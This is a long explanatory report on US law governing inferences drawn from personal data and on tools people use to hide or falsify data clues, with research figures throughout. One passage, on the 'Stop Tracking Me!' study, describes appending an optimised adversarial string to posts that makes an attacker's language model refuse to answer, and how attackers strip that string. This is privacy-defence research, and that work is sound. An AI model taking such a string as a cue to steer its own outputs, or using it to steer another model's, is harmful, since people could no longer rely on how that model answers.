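The United States has no general federal privacy statute like the GDPR. Federal laws protect particular kinds of data, such as hospital records, bank records, credit reports and information that websites collect from children under 13. None of them covers a pregnancy score that a supermarket calculates from groceries. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, as it did against the data broker Mobilewalla, but it chooses its own cases. An American's rights over an inference therefore depend mainly on which state they live in and whether a court will hear their complaint.

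### California's right to see an inference

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other data "to create a profile about a consumer", reflecting such things as preferences, psychological trends or intelligence. European courts, by contrast, had to decide case by case whether inferences count as personal data. The California act applies mainly to large businesses and to those that trade heavily in personal data.

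It was less clear whether people could see the inferences a business had made itself. The act gives them a right to the information a business has "collected about" them, and a business could argue that it had created its inferences rather than collected them. A state legislator asked California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, about this, and *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022) rejected the argument because the act refers to information "about" the consumer, which need not come from the consumer.

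Under the opinion, a business must disclose an inference if it drew the inference from the kinds of information the act lists, such as purchases, online activity or location, and used the inference to build a profile. Bonta and Lee take building a profile to mean predicting an important characteristic of the person.

Suppose the woman who read the debt-advice page lives in California and orders a kettle from the same site. The site uses her address to look up her nine-digit ZIP code for the delivery, then deletes the code. Bonta and Lee give a similar example of an inference that a business need not disclose, because the business doesn't use it to build a profile. The entry "serious debt: 34%" meets both conditions for disclosure, since the site drew it from her browsing and uses it to predict her behaviour. If the site had kept the ZIP code and used it to estimate her income, it would have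 to disclose that estimate too, even if the estimate relied partly on public records.

The second condition may also cover unlabelled patterns, such as a recommender's embeddings. It excludes inferences that a business uses for purposes other than "predicting, targeting, or affecting consumer behavior", but recommenders use embeddings to predict behaviour. The opinion doesn't discuss embeddings, however.

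Businesses had warned that disclosing inferences could reveal trade secrets. Bonta and Lee replied that a business has to disclose what its algorithm concluded about a person, but not the algorithm. They had seen no concrete example of an inference that was itself a trade secret. A business can still withhold an inference if it proves that the inference is a trade secret, but it must explain the refusal in terms the person can understand.

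The opinion doesn't bind the courts, although they usually give such opinions considerable weight. It also concerns only the right to see an inference. California's right to delete covers information that a business collected from the consumer, so a business could argue that it may keep inferences it made itself. Connecticut extended its right to delete to certain inferences in October 2026, according to the law firm Hunton. Californians can ask a business to correct inaccurate information, but a statistical score such as "34%" is as hard to correct there as in Europe. They can also ask a business to stop selling their information, for example through a browser signal called Global Privacy Control.

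### Automated decisions in California

California's privacy agency has since adopted rules on automated decisions, which took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already automate such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to meet the main requirements. The rules apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in a decision about someone's finances, housing, education, work or healthcare. The business must notify people beforehand and explain on request how the software reached its result about them. It must also let them opt out, unless an exception applies, such as when it offers an appeal to a human reviewer.

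These rules would apply to a lender that let software refuse the woman a loan because of the 34%, but not to a site that used the same figure to choose her advertisements, because the rules exclude advertising. An earlier draft covered profiling for behavioural advertising, but the agency removed that part after businesses objected. The final rules still require a business to assess the risks before it uses software to infer someone's health, interests or finances from their presence at a sensitive place, such as a clinic or a place of worship, but this requirement doesn't give the person a right to refuse.

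### Colorado's sensitive data inferences

Colorado regulates the making of some inferences as well as access to them. Its privacy rules define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions a business draws from personal data and uses to indicate someone's race or ethnic origin, religion, health, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. For example, location data showing a phone at a mosque become sensitive if a business uses them to infer the owner's religion.

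Colorado's definition depends on what the business does with the data, like the British regulator's approach and unlike the EU court's. Its list also omits political opinions and debt, so a recommender that learned its users' politics would not need their consent, even if it labelled them, and the site that estimated the woman's debts would not need hers.

A business generally needs consent to use a sensitive inference. It can do without consent only for people over 13, and only if it meets all of these conditions:

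- the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable customer
- it deletes the inference and the underlying data within 24 hours
- it shares neither with anyone else
- it uses them only for the purpose it disclosed

These rules are hard to apply to people the business can't identify. In an article for IAPP, a professional association, privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey imagines a smart home assistant that detects its owner's spouse coming home late every night and starts recommending supplements for insomnia. The company has inferred something about the health of a person who has no account and whose name it may not know. It can't easily ask the spouse for consent, and finding out who the spouse is would mean collecting more data.

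The company's safest course is not to make the inference. If it does, it could delete the inference without knowing whom it concerned, but deletion alone would not satisfy the exception, since the purpose would hardly be obvious to someone who has never dealt with the company. The company could also argue that the law doesn't apply, because personal data must relate to an identifiable person. That argument is weak if the assistant can tell the spouse apart from everyone else in the house and link the spouse to an address.

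Washington's My Health My Data Act covers only health data, but its definition includes information that a business has "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information". The state Attorney General's guidance gives the example of a retailer's pregnancy prediction score, evidently referring to Target. Under this act, Maya's supermarket would usually need her consent to calculate such a score. Virginia's privacy law requires consent to use data "revealing" a health diagnosis and doesn't mention inferences. The supermarket could therefore argue more plausibly in Virginia that a probability doesn't reveal a diagnosis.

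### *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

A right to see an inference is less useful if people can't enforce it themselves. California's privacy act lets people sue a business after certain data breaches, but not when it refuses to disclose an inference, so they have to rely on the state's regulators. Even when a statute lets people sue, a federal court will hear the case only if they have suffered a concrete injury.

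In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in California. The dealer ordered a credit check from TransUnion, which reported that Ramirez's name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people American companies may not do business with. The dealer refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it instead. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, a method that was bound to flag mostly innocent people because very few Americans are on the list.

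Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried the same kind of alert. A federal statute requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to ensure that their reports are accurate, and allows consumers to sue bureaus that fail to. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses during the period covered by the case could claim damages for this failure.

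The majority compared the false alerts to defamation, which requires someone to communicate the false statement to another person. It compared the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The majority held that the risk of TransUnion sending out those alerts was not enough for damages, because it had not come about. The people in those files had not shown that the risk itself distressed them, and many may not have known about it.

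Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, thought this underestimated the danger. TransUnion had sent out 1,853 of the 8,185 reports, about 23%, within seven months. He also argued that Congress had given each consumer a personal right to accurate handling of their file, and that violating such a right should be enough for the consumer to sue.

The ruling makes it difficult to sue in federal court over a false profile that never leaves the company. If the shopping site wrongly recorded that the woman was in serious debt but did nothing with the label, she probably could not claim damages in federal court, even under a statute that expressly allowed them. EU law, by contrast, let the Austrian man who sued the postal company seek compensation for distress, even though his label had not left the company either.

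The ruling doesn't settle what happens when a company uses a false label without sharing it. A credit bureau does most of its damage by sending reports to others, but a large platform can hold the profile, choose the ads and set the prices itself, without disclosing anything. If a false label made the woman pay more, her financial loss would count as a concrete injury. If it only made her see more loan advertisements, injury would be harder to show.

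The federal restriction doesn't apply to regulators enforcing state law in state courts, and those courts can set their own rules about who may sue. The same false profile could therefore support a case in one state's courts but not in federal court.

### State laws on surveillance pricing

The newest state laws regulate how companies use personal data to set prices, whether or not they share the data with anyone else. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026. It draws on the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* and on *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), a comparison of three of the laws by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

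| Law | What it restricts | Data covered | Main exemptions | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, since November 2025 | Businesses must disclose personalised prices | Data linkable to a person or device | Insurers, many financial firms, fares based on distance and time | Up to $1,000 per violation, after a warning |
| Maryland, since October 2026 | Large food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to raise a person's price for untaxed food | Personal data, collected or bought | Promotions, loyalty schemes, cost differences, prices offered in return for data with consent | Up to $10,000, or $25,000 for repeat violations, after 45 days to fix the problem |
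| Connecticut, from July 2027 | Shops and delivery services may not personalise prices; other online sellers must disclose increases | Personal data collected through technology | Certain discounts, loyalty schemes, cost differences | Up to $5,000 per wilful violation |
| New Jersey, from August 2027 | Nobody may personalise prices for groceries, including household and pet supplies | Personal data, including inferred data | Cost differences, disclosed discounts, loyalty schemes | Damages; shoppers can sue for three times their losses |

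The Connecticut General Assembly revised the state's rules several times in 2026. The final version is in *Public Act No. 26-130* (2026).

Only New Jersey's definition explicitly mentions inferred data, but the other laws probably cover it too, because a score attached to a customer's account is linkable to that customer. A Connecticut shop might argue that it derived the score rather than collected it, but a price based on the score would still depend indirectly on data the shop collected.

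The exemptions for discounts matter more. Suppose a shop wants Ana to pay $10 for a box of nappies and Ben to pay $8. It could set the price at $8 and charge Ana $2 extra, or set it at $10 and give Ben $2 off. Maryland's law applies to higher prices, so the shop has a strong reason to choose the second method and call it a promotion. New Jersey's law also covers reductions, and allows them only under conditions that the shop discloses and applies uniformly.

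New Jersey is also the only one of these states to let shoppers sue under its pricing law. The Future of Privacy Forum points out it is unclear how a court would calculate a shopper's loss. If a shop gave every customer a personalised price, there would be no ordinary price to compare it with.

New York's current law requires businesses to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Shoppers learn that the price is personalised, but not which data or inferences the business used, or whether they are paying more than other people. The National Retail Federation, an industry group, sued to block the law, arguing that the notice was misleading and ominous, and that forcing shops to display it violated their freedom of speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025.

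The FTC's approach is similar to New York's current law. In August 2026 it proposed a policy under which businesses that fail to tell consumers how they use personal data to set prices may be breaking federal law. It also said it had no authority to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. In October it ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to answer questions about their use of personal data (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). Their answers may supply some of the evidence about actual prices that the FTC's earlier study lacked.

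### New York's unsigned ban

New York's legislature passed a much broader bill, the One Fair Price Act, on 4 June 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act on it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* (Clark, 2026) reported that she was still deciding on 19 November. In early December there was no indication that she had signed it.

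The act would replace the disclosure rule with a ban on using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods or services. The ban would cover almost everything that people buy for personal use. The act would also bar businesses from collecting or selling data for this purpose. Businesses could be fined up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $20,000 for each later one, and courts could order them to repay customers. During negotiations, lawmakers removed a provision that would have let individuals sue.

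The bill would still allow insurers to personalise prices, lenders to use credit reports, and shops to offer several kinds of disclosed discount. One of these exemptions distinguishes declared from inferred data. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would let a shop give a discount to a group such as teachers or veterans only if customers say that they belong to it, and the shop could not work out their membership from other data. A student could get a discount by declaring that she is one, but not because the shop had guessed it from her textbooks.

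The act might not protect Maya, whose supermarket withdrew her discounts on prams after inferring that she was pregnant. It would let a shop base discounts on a customer's past purchases there, as long as the shop disclosed this and didn't combine the purchase records with other data. The supermarket could say it had complied, but Maya could reply that its model also relied on due dates supplied by members of its baby club. The supermarket would also have to offer the discount to everyone who met its published conditions, and it may not want to publish a condition that excludes women it thinks are pregnant.

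Businesses object that the act would stop shops from lowering prices as well as raising them. The Business Council of New York State (2026), criticising an earlier draft, gave the example of a shopper who leaves a winter coat in her online basket and receives an offer of 10% off. The council began a six-figure campaign against the bill on 18 November and was still urging a veto on 1 December, according to Bolt (2026), in *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*. The office of Attorney General Letitia James, which helped write the bill, disputes the council's interpretation. In a statement published by the New York State Senate (2026), a sponsor says the bill preserves common discounts if shops offer them fairly and disclose the criteria.

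The council seems to be right about the coat. The final text lets a shop advertise a discount to win a customer back, but it doesn't list browsing history among the data a shop may use to set a special price. The shop could email her about a sale open to everyone, but an extra 10% off for her alone would probably be unlawful. Whether shoppers would be worse off without such offers depends on how the shop changes its ordinary price. If the shop had set a high price for the coat because it expected to give hesitant buyers a discount, a ban could lead it to charge everyone less.

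Hochul could also sign the bill on condition that the legislature amends it in January 2027, a common arrangement in New York, and the amendments could change which discounts are permitted. New York City's council has passed its own ban by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation.

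## Can users protect themselves by hiding clues or adding false ones?

Users can make some inferences harder, but no tool researchers have tested stops all of them. Some tools keep data from reaching a company, others remove clues from what a person writes, and others add false clues to what a company records.

| Approach | What it changes | Who can still infer | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
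| Tracker blockers | Fewer outside companies see a visit | The site itself, and trackers that evade the blocker | Several browsers, and extensions for others |
| Global Privacy Control | Sites covered by some state laws must stop selling and sharing the user's data | The site and its service providers | Some browsers and extensions |
| Memory and advertising settings | What an assistant reuses, or which ads appear | The company that runs the service | Most large services |
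| Text anonymisers | The clues in a post or message | Anyone who can use the clues that remain | Commercial tools for names and places, research software for subtler clues |
| False behaviour | The record of what a person did | Anyone who can filter out the noise or average it away | The AdNauseam extension, and research software |

### Keeping data from companies

When the woman in the debt example opens the debt-advice page, the site learns of the visit, and advertising companies may too, because their trackers run on the page. Firefox and Brave have built-in tracker blockers, and other browsers can use extensions. If a blocker works, an advertising company doesn't know whether she visited, so its estimate of the probability that she is in debt stays at the base rate of 5%, but the site's estimate still rises to 34%.

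Blockers don't always work. Some rely on lists of known trackers, and advertisers have evaded these by changing the trackers' web addresses, according to *HARPO* (Zhang, Psounis and colleagues, 2021). Some sites also withhold their content when they detect a blocker.

Global Privacy Control sends each site a signal that the user opts out of the sale and sharing of personal data. It doesn't block anything, so it relies on the law to make sites comply. Every major browser adopted an earlier signal, Do Not Track, but it failed because no law required sites to obey it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, says California's 2022 settlement with the cosmetics chain Sephora established that ignoring Global Privacy Control breaks state law. By November 2025, at least four states required businesses to respect it, according to *Technical Report* (2025). California will require every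 browser to include it from 2027. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes compliance as improving steadily but slowly.

Even a site that complies can keep making inferences. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) explains that a business may still pass data to "service providers", whose contracts must forbid them from using the data for their own purposes. The shopping site could therefore pay another company to calculate its "serious debt: 34%" entry, keep the entry, and use it to choose what the woman sees, but it could not sell the entry to a lender.

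The measured effects are modest. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) quotes a finding that turning the signal on reduced what the researchers called "intractable" cookies by 30% on average. Cookies are small files that sites and trackers store in a browser to recognise it. A test of American banks, *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025), found 64 websites that respected the signal, while 1,454 banks, or 70.1%, allowed cookies from other companies. Some of the banks may be too small for California's law to apply.

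Settings inside a service work differently, because the company already has the data. Deleting a ChatGPT memory note keeps that note out of later conversations, but the messages it came from may remain stored. *PromptPET* (Yang and Iqbal, 2026) notes that AI companies may keep deleted conversations for safety reviews or because the law requires it.

Outsiders can rarely check whether such settings do what users expect. In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers who had installed its browser extension. It compared the recommendations people got after rejecting a video with those shown to a group whose rejections never reached YouTube. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of similar unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the viewing history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%. YouTube objected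 that it doesn't intend these controls to filter out whole topics.

Mozilla's test is old, and it measured recommendations rather than inferences. A video service could stop showing someone videos about loans and still use its estimate of their debts to choose advertisements.

### Removing clues from text

Blockers can't protect what someone posts in public. Suppose someone writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now. Deleting the "25" doesn't hide their age, because anyone can look up when the iPhone came out. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* to argue that anonymisers should be judged by whether a language model can still guess the fact, not by how many revealing words they remove.

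Their own anonymiser uses language models in two roles. One infers the writer's attributes and explains which clues it used. The other rewrites those clues, and the first repeats its inference on the new text. The cycle continues until the inferences fail or it reaches a set number of rounds.

Staab and colleagues tested the method on comments by 426 Reddit users, with GPT-4 as the attacker. GPT-4 correctly guessed 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments, 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked names, places and similar details, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. In a separate study of invented comments, 50 people judged 93% of the rewritten samples to be acceptable replacements in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the masked ones.

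The method hides specific facts better than general ones. After three rounds of anonymisation, GPT-4 named the right city in 1.3% of cases but the right country in 46.1%. The model could also guess correctly just from what is typical of a group. In one example, the anonymiser had removed every mention of the writer's sex from a text about shades of lipstick, but the model still guessed that she was a woman. To prevent that guess, she would have had to write about something else.

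GPT-4 both guided the rewriting and carried out the final attack, so a newer model might use clues that GPT-4 missed. Staab and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee anonymity against a stronger attacker or one who has other information about the writer.

A more recent defence tries to stop the attacker's model from answering. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, rewrite a post and then add a short string of text to it. Their software randomly changes the string until the attacker's model is likely to begin its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the rewriting and the string were used together, the accuracy of most of the open models they tested fell from around 50% to below 5%.

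To find a suitable string, the software needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words. The researchers couldn't get these from closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they tested only the rewriting against those models. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, its accuracy as an attacker fell from 71% to 27%, and Gemini's from 68% to 24%. The earlier method by Staab and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's accuracy slightly more, to 26%.

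An attacker who expects the string can also remove it. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o clean up anything suspicious in posts protected by the string alone before the attack. This raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 from 0% to 34%, compared with 57% on unprotected posts. The string also wouldn't stop an ordinary statistical classifier, which cannot refuse.

The usefulness scores miss some of the drawbacks. Posts with the string added were 98% similar in meaning to the originals, but readers would probably notice the odd text. In one example of rewriting, a man in Montreal recalls his teenage obsession with James Bond films. The new version mentions only "famous movies" and "a person in a city", and the model wrongly infers that he is a woman. The rewriting hides his sex, but it also removes the reference to Bond, so readers can't discuss those films with him.

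### Warning users before an assistant remembers

Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield after studying ChatGPT's memory notes. Before the user sends a message, it predicts what the assistant might save, warns the user and suggests a different wording. For example, it can reword a user's statement that they need to quit cannabis as a general question about how people quit.

Dash and colleagues tested two versions of their rewriting system on about 36 messages. GPT-4o rated 94% of the rewritten messages from one version and all of those from the other as tying the user less closely to personal details. The researchers themselves judged that 87% and 91% of the rewritten messages preserved the answer's usefulness.

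The researchers didn't test whether ChatGPT then saved fewer sensitive notes. The tool is designed for assistants that record what users say about themselves, and it offers less protection against a company that analyses what they ask. For example, people who want to quit cannabis are much more likely than others to ask how to quit, so even a question phrased in general terms is a strong clue.

### TrackMeNot, AdNauseam and the case for obfuscation

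Other tools leave the real clues in place and surround them with false ones. TrackMeNot, a Firefox extension, sends random searches so that the user's own are harder to pick out. AdNauseam hides advertisements from the user and clicks some of them in the background, so that clicks are a less reliable sign of what the user likes. Helen Nissenbaum, who developed the theory of contextual integrity, helped create both.

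She and Finn Brunton defend such tools in their book *Obfuscation* (2015). One of their examples is chaff, the strips of foil that aircraft dropped in the Second World War to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. They argue that companies know far more about users than users know about companies, and that people often can't refuse collection without giving up services they need. Obfuscation lets people resist without a company's cooperation, even if it only gives them more time.

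Critics object that these tools waste resources, deceive companies and harm advertisers. A few extra searches use little data compared with watching a video, but the waste would matter more if a tool ran an AI model for every false request. Deception needs more justification. Zhang and colleagues argue that falsifying one's browsing record is acceptable because users can't realistically understand or refuse most tracking. That argument is weaker for someone who could turn on a blocker, and it wouldn't justify lying on a loan application.

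AdNauseam, a browser extension that Google removed from its Chrome store in 2017, is the tool most likely to harm advertisers. If a small shop pays 50p per click, 100 false clicks cost it £50. An advertising network can protect the shop by detecting false clicks and not charging for them. *Clicktok* (Nagaraja and Shah, 2019) reports experiments on click fraud, though not on AdNauseam, in which one method detected about 81% of false clicks and another detected 95%. But a network that recognises a false click can also leave it out of the user's profile, so AdNauseam protects its users best when its clicks go undetected and advertisers are most likely to pay for them.

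### Can observers filter out the noise?

Random searches differ from real ones in ways that software can detect. Someone planning a holiday might search for flights, then hotels, then the weather, but random searches aren't related in this way. Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012), in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, grouped searches by meaning and separated a substantial number of users' real searches from TrackMeNot's fake ones. *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) trained classifiers to tell fake searches from real ones, and found TrackMeNot's fakes easier to identify than those its own method produced.

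Besides wording, *TrackMeNot* (2011), a paper on the tool's design, considers the timing and frequency of searches as clues that could expose false ones. It also notes that a search engine still learns the user's login name and internet address. *Your Interests According to Google* (2016) says that rare search terms or automatically generated technical data can give false searches away. It also reports that users of such tools stood out because few people had adopted them.

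### Harpo

Zhang and colleagues built Harpo, a system that learns which false page visits most distort a tracker's profile of a user. They created thousands of artificial browsing histories, recorded the interests that the data broker Oracle assigned to each one and how much advertisers bid to reach it, and trained models to predict both. They then trained Harpo against these models by trial and error, rewarding it whenever a false page made the profile less accurate or raised the bids. In use, Harpo opens the false pages in background tabs. In the main tests, about one page in ten was false.

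The researchers then tested Harpo against Oracle's real system. They compared it with adapted versions of AdNauseam and of TrackThis, a Mozilla tool that opens a fixed list of pages. The table shows the share of interests in each profile that were there only because of the tool.

| Tool | Artificial histories | Histories based on real people's searches |
|---|---|---|
| AdNauseam | 12.9% | 5.5% |
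| TrackThis | 32.7% | 13.0% |
| Harpo | 43.2% | 45.1% |

Harpo was the most effective, but it mainly added false interests. In the artificial histories, it added an average of 3.89 false interests and removed 1.33 real ones, which implies that roughly four in five of the original interests remained. If the woman's original interests had included "debt", a lender could probably still have used it to find her, though along with more people who had been wrongly given that interest.

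Advertisers' average bids for the artificial histories rose from $0.29 to $1.82 per thousand views. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a gain in privacy because it shows that advertisers had misjudged the user, but it also means advertisers were willing to pay more to reach that person.

A false interest can be as unwelcome as a true one, so one version lets users protect chosen interests from change. In tests, it altered an average of 0.12 of these interests, compared with 0.71 for the ordinary version.

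A tracker could respond by looking for signs of Harpo. The researchers trained a detector and found Harpo harder to spot than the other two tools at the same level of privacy, though it became easier to spot when it added more false pages. Their detector examined only the pages' topics, but a real tracker could also check whether a page had opened in a background tab. Harpo isn't designed to protect users from a company that knows who they are, such as a social network they have logged in to. The results may not apply to today's systems, because Oracle closed its advertising business in 2024 and Harpo exists as published research code.

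### How noise wears off

Even if nobody can distinguish false visits from real ones, an observer can learn a lot by watching for long enough. Suppose a tool gives every user of the shopping site an extra 50% chance of visiting the debt-advice page each week. Among people in debt, 40% would visit anyway and the tool sends half of the other 60%, which makes 70%. Among everyone else, 4% would visit anyway and the tool sends half of the other 96%, which makes 52%. The likelihood ratio for one visit falls from 10 to:

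0.70 / 0.52 ≈ 1.35

One week's visit now raises the estimated chance of debt from 5% to only about 7%, compared with 34% without the tool.

Over 50 weeks, a person in debt will typically visit in 35 and stay away in 15. Each week with a visit multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.52, and each week without one multiplies them by 0.30/0.48:

1/19 × (0.70/0.52)³⁵ × (0.30/0.48)¹⁵ ≈ 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of about 60%. After 100 weeks, the typical figure would be about 98%. But individual scores vary widely by chance. After 50 weeks, someone in debt who happened to visit in 32 of them would score about 13%, while someone who visited in 38 would score about 94%.

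The calculation assumes that the observer knows how often the tool acts, that the debt lasts all year, and that the weeks within each group are independent. Real visits often come in bursts, as when a student spends a month on an essay about debt, so 50 weeks would usually provide less evidence than the calculation suggests. An observer who could identify some of the false visits would learn faster.

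If the site doesn't know about the tool, it will keep giving visitors a score of 34%. In one week, about 4,940 of the 9,500 people who are not in debt would get that score, and some of them might start to see advertisements for expensive loans. The tool would make 350 visitors in debt harder to pick out, but it would also lead the site to label thousands of others falsely.

A tool could hide the difference completely by visiting the page every week for everyone, as long as the false visits looked real. But it would have to do the same for every other clue that someone is in debt.

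### Decoys for chatbots and AI agents

The same problem affects newer tools that add false requests to conversations with AI. PromptPET, which Yang and Iqbal describe, runs a language model on the user's computer to find revealing details in a message. It can delete a detail, make it vaguer, replace it or add a decoy. If someone asks for a therapist, for example, it can add a request for a dentist, tell the chatbot to answer the two separately, and remove the answer about the dentist from the reply.

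Yang and Iqbal assume that the attacker is the chatbot's provider, which answers honestly but also builds an advertising profile. They tested their system on 2,182 real messages, with GPT-4.1 as the provider. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system raised privacy from 0.21 to about 0.78 but lowered usefulness from 0.90 to about 0.75. The provider could still recover much of the profile in 17.5% of cases, and in 7.6% the answer lost much of its usefulness. The system also added a median of 11.6 seconds to replies that normally took 4.7.

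The privacy score overstates how much decoys protect users. A user who asks for a therapist is scored as better protected if the profile also contains a dentist, even though the provider still receives the real request. If the same person asks about therapists again the next week and the decoy is a vet, the provider could identify the real request because it recurs. Follow-up questions would also be about the real request. Yang and Iqbal tested only single messages and left comparisons across messages for later work. They argue that the law would deter providers from trying to undo users' privacy tools in this way.

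*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) assumes a different attacker, such as an internet provider, who sees which websites an AI agent visits but not the user's request. In tests on synthetic users, the attacker could infer about 6 to 10 traits with high accuracy for most users after three sessions and 12 to 14 after seven. As a defence, the researchers ran a decoy request for each real one, chosen to suit an invented person with different traits. The attacker's accuracy fell by 24% on occupational traits, 8% on demographic traits and 4% on psychological traits, but didn't change on behavioural traits.

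Avoiding clues may work about as well as adding false ones. The researchers also scored how closely an attacker's reconstruction matched the original request. Five decoys reduced the similarity score from 0.492 to 0.368. Limiting what the attacker saw to a tenth of the websites reduced it to 0.375, and the agent's reports were about as good. Visiting fewer sites would also save time, whereas each decoy requires another full search.

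Badly chosen decoys can help the observer. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) added neutral searches to people's records to mislead one method of guessing. A second method, which the searches were not designed to mislead, then got 18 answers right instead of 16, because six of its correct answers became wrong but eight wrong ones became right. An observer who had an earlier copy of the records, or could identify all the additions, recovered the original answers exactly.

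### Other people's data

All these tools change one person's record but do little about what a company has learned from everyone else. Suppose 450 of the 500 people in debt on the shopping site keep their debts secret, and only 50 reveal them on a form. The site can still use those 50 to estimate how often people in debt visit the advice page. The true rate is 40%, and the estimate will typically be within about seven percentage points of it. If the site knows the other figures, it will then calculate a probability of debt between about 30% and 38% from one visit, close to the 34% it would calculate with everyone's data.

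Attribution Shield shows how little data such predictions can require. Dash and colleagues trained one version of its memory predictor on about 87 messages from five randomly chosen users, and tested it on the messages of all 65 users who had notes. The researchers themselves rated about 78% of its predicted notes as very similar to the ones ChatGPT had saved. Attribution Shield uses these predictions to protect people, but a company could use the same method to profile users who had never shared their notes with it.

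The woman can still partly protect herself. If she reads about debt somewhere the site can't observe, that visit won't raise her score. But other clues, such as her switch to cheaper brands, still will unless nearly everyone whose debts the site knows about also withholds their data, which she can't arrange.
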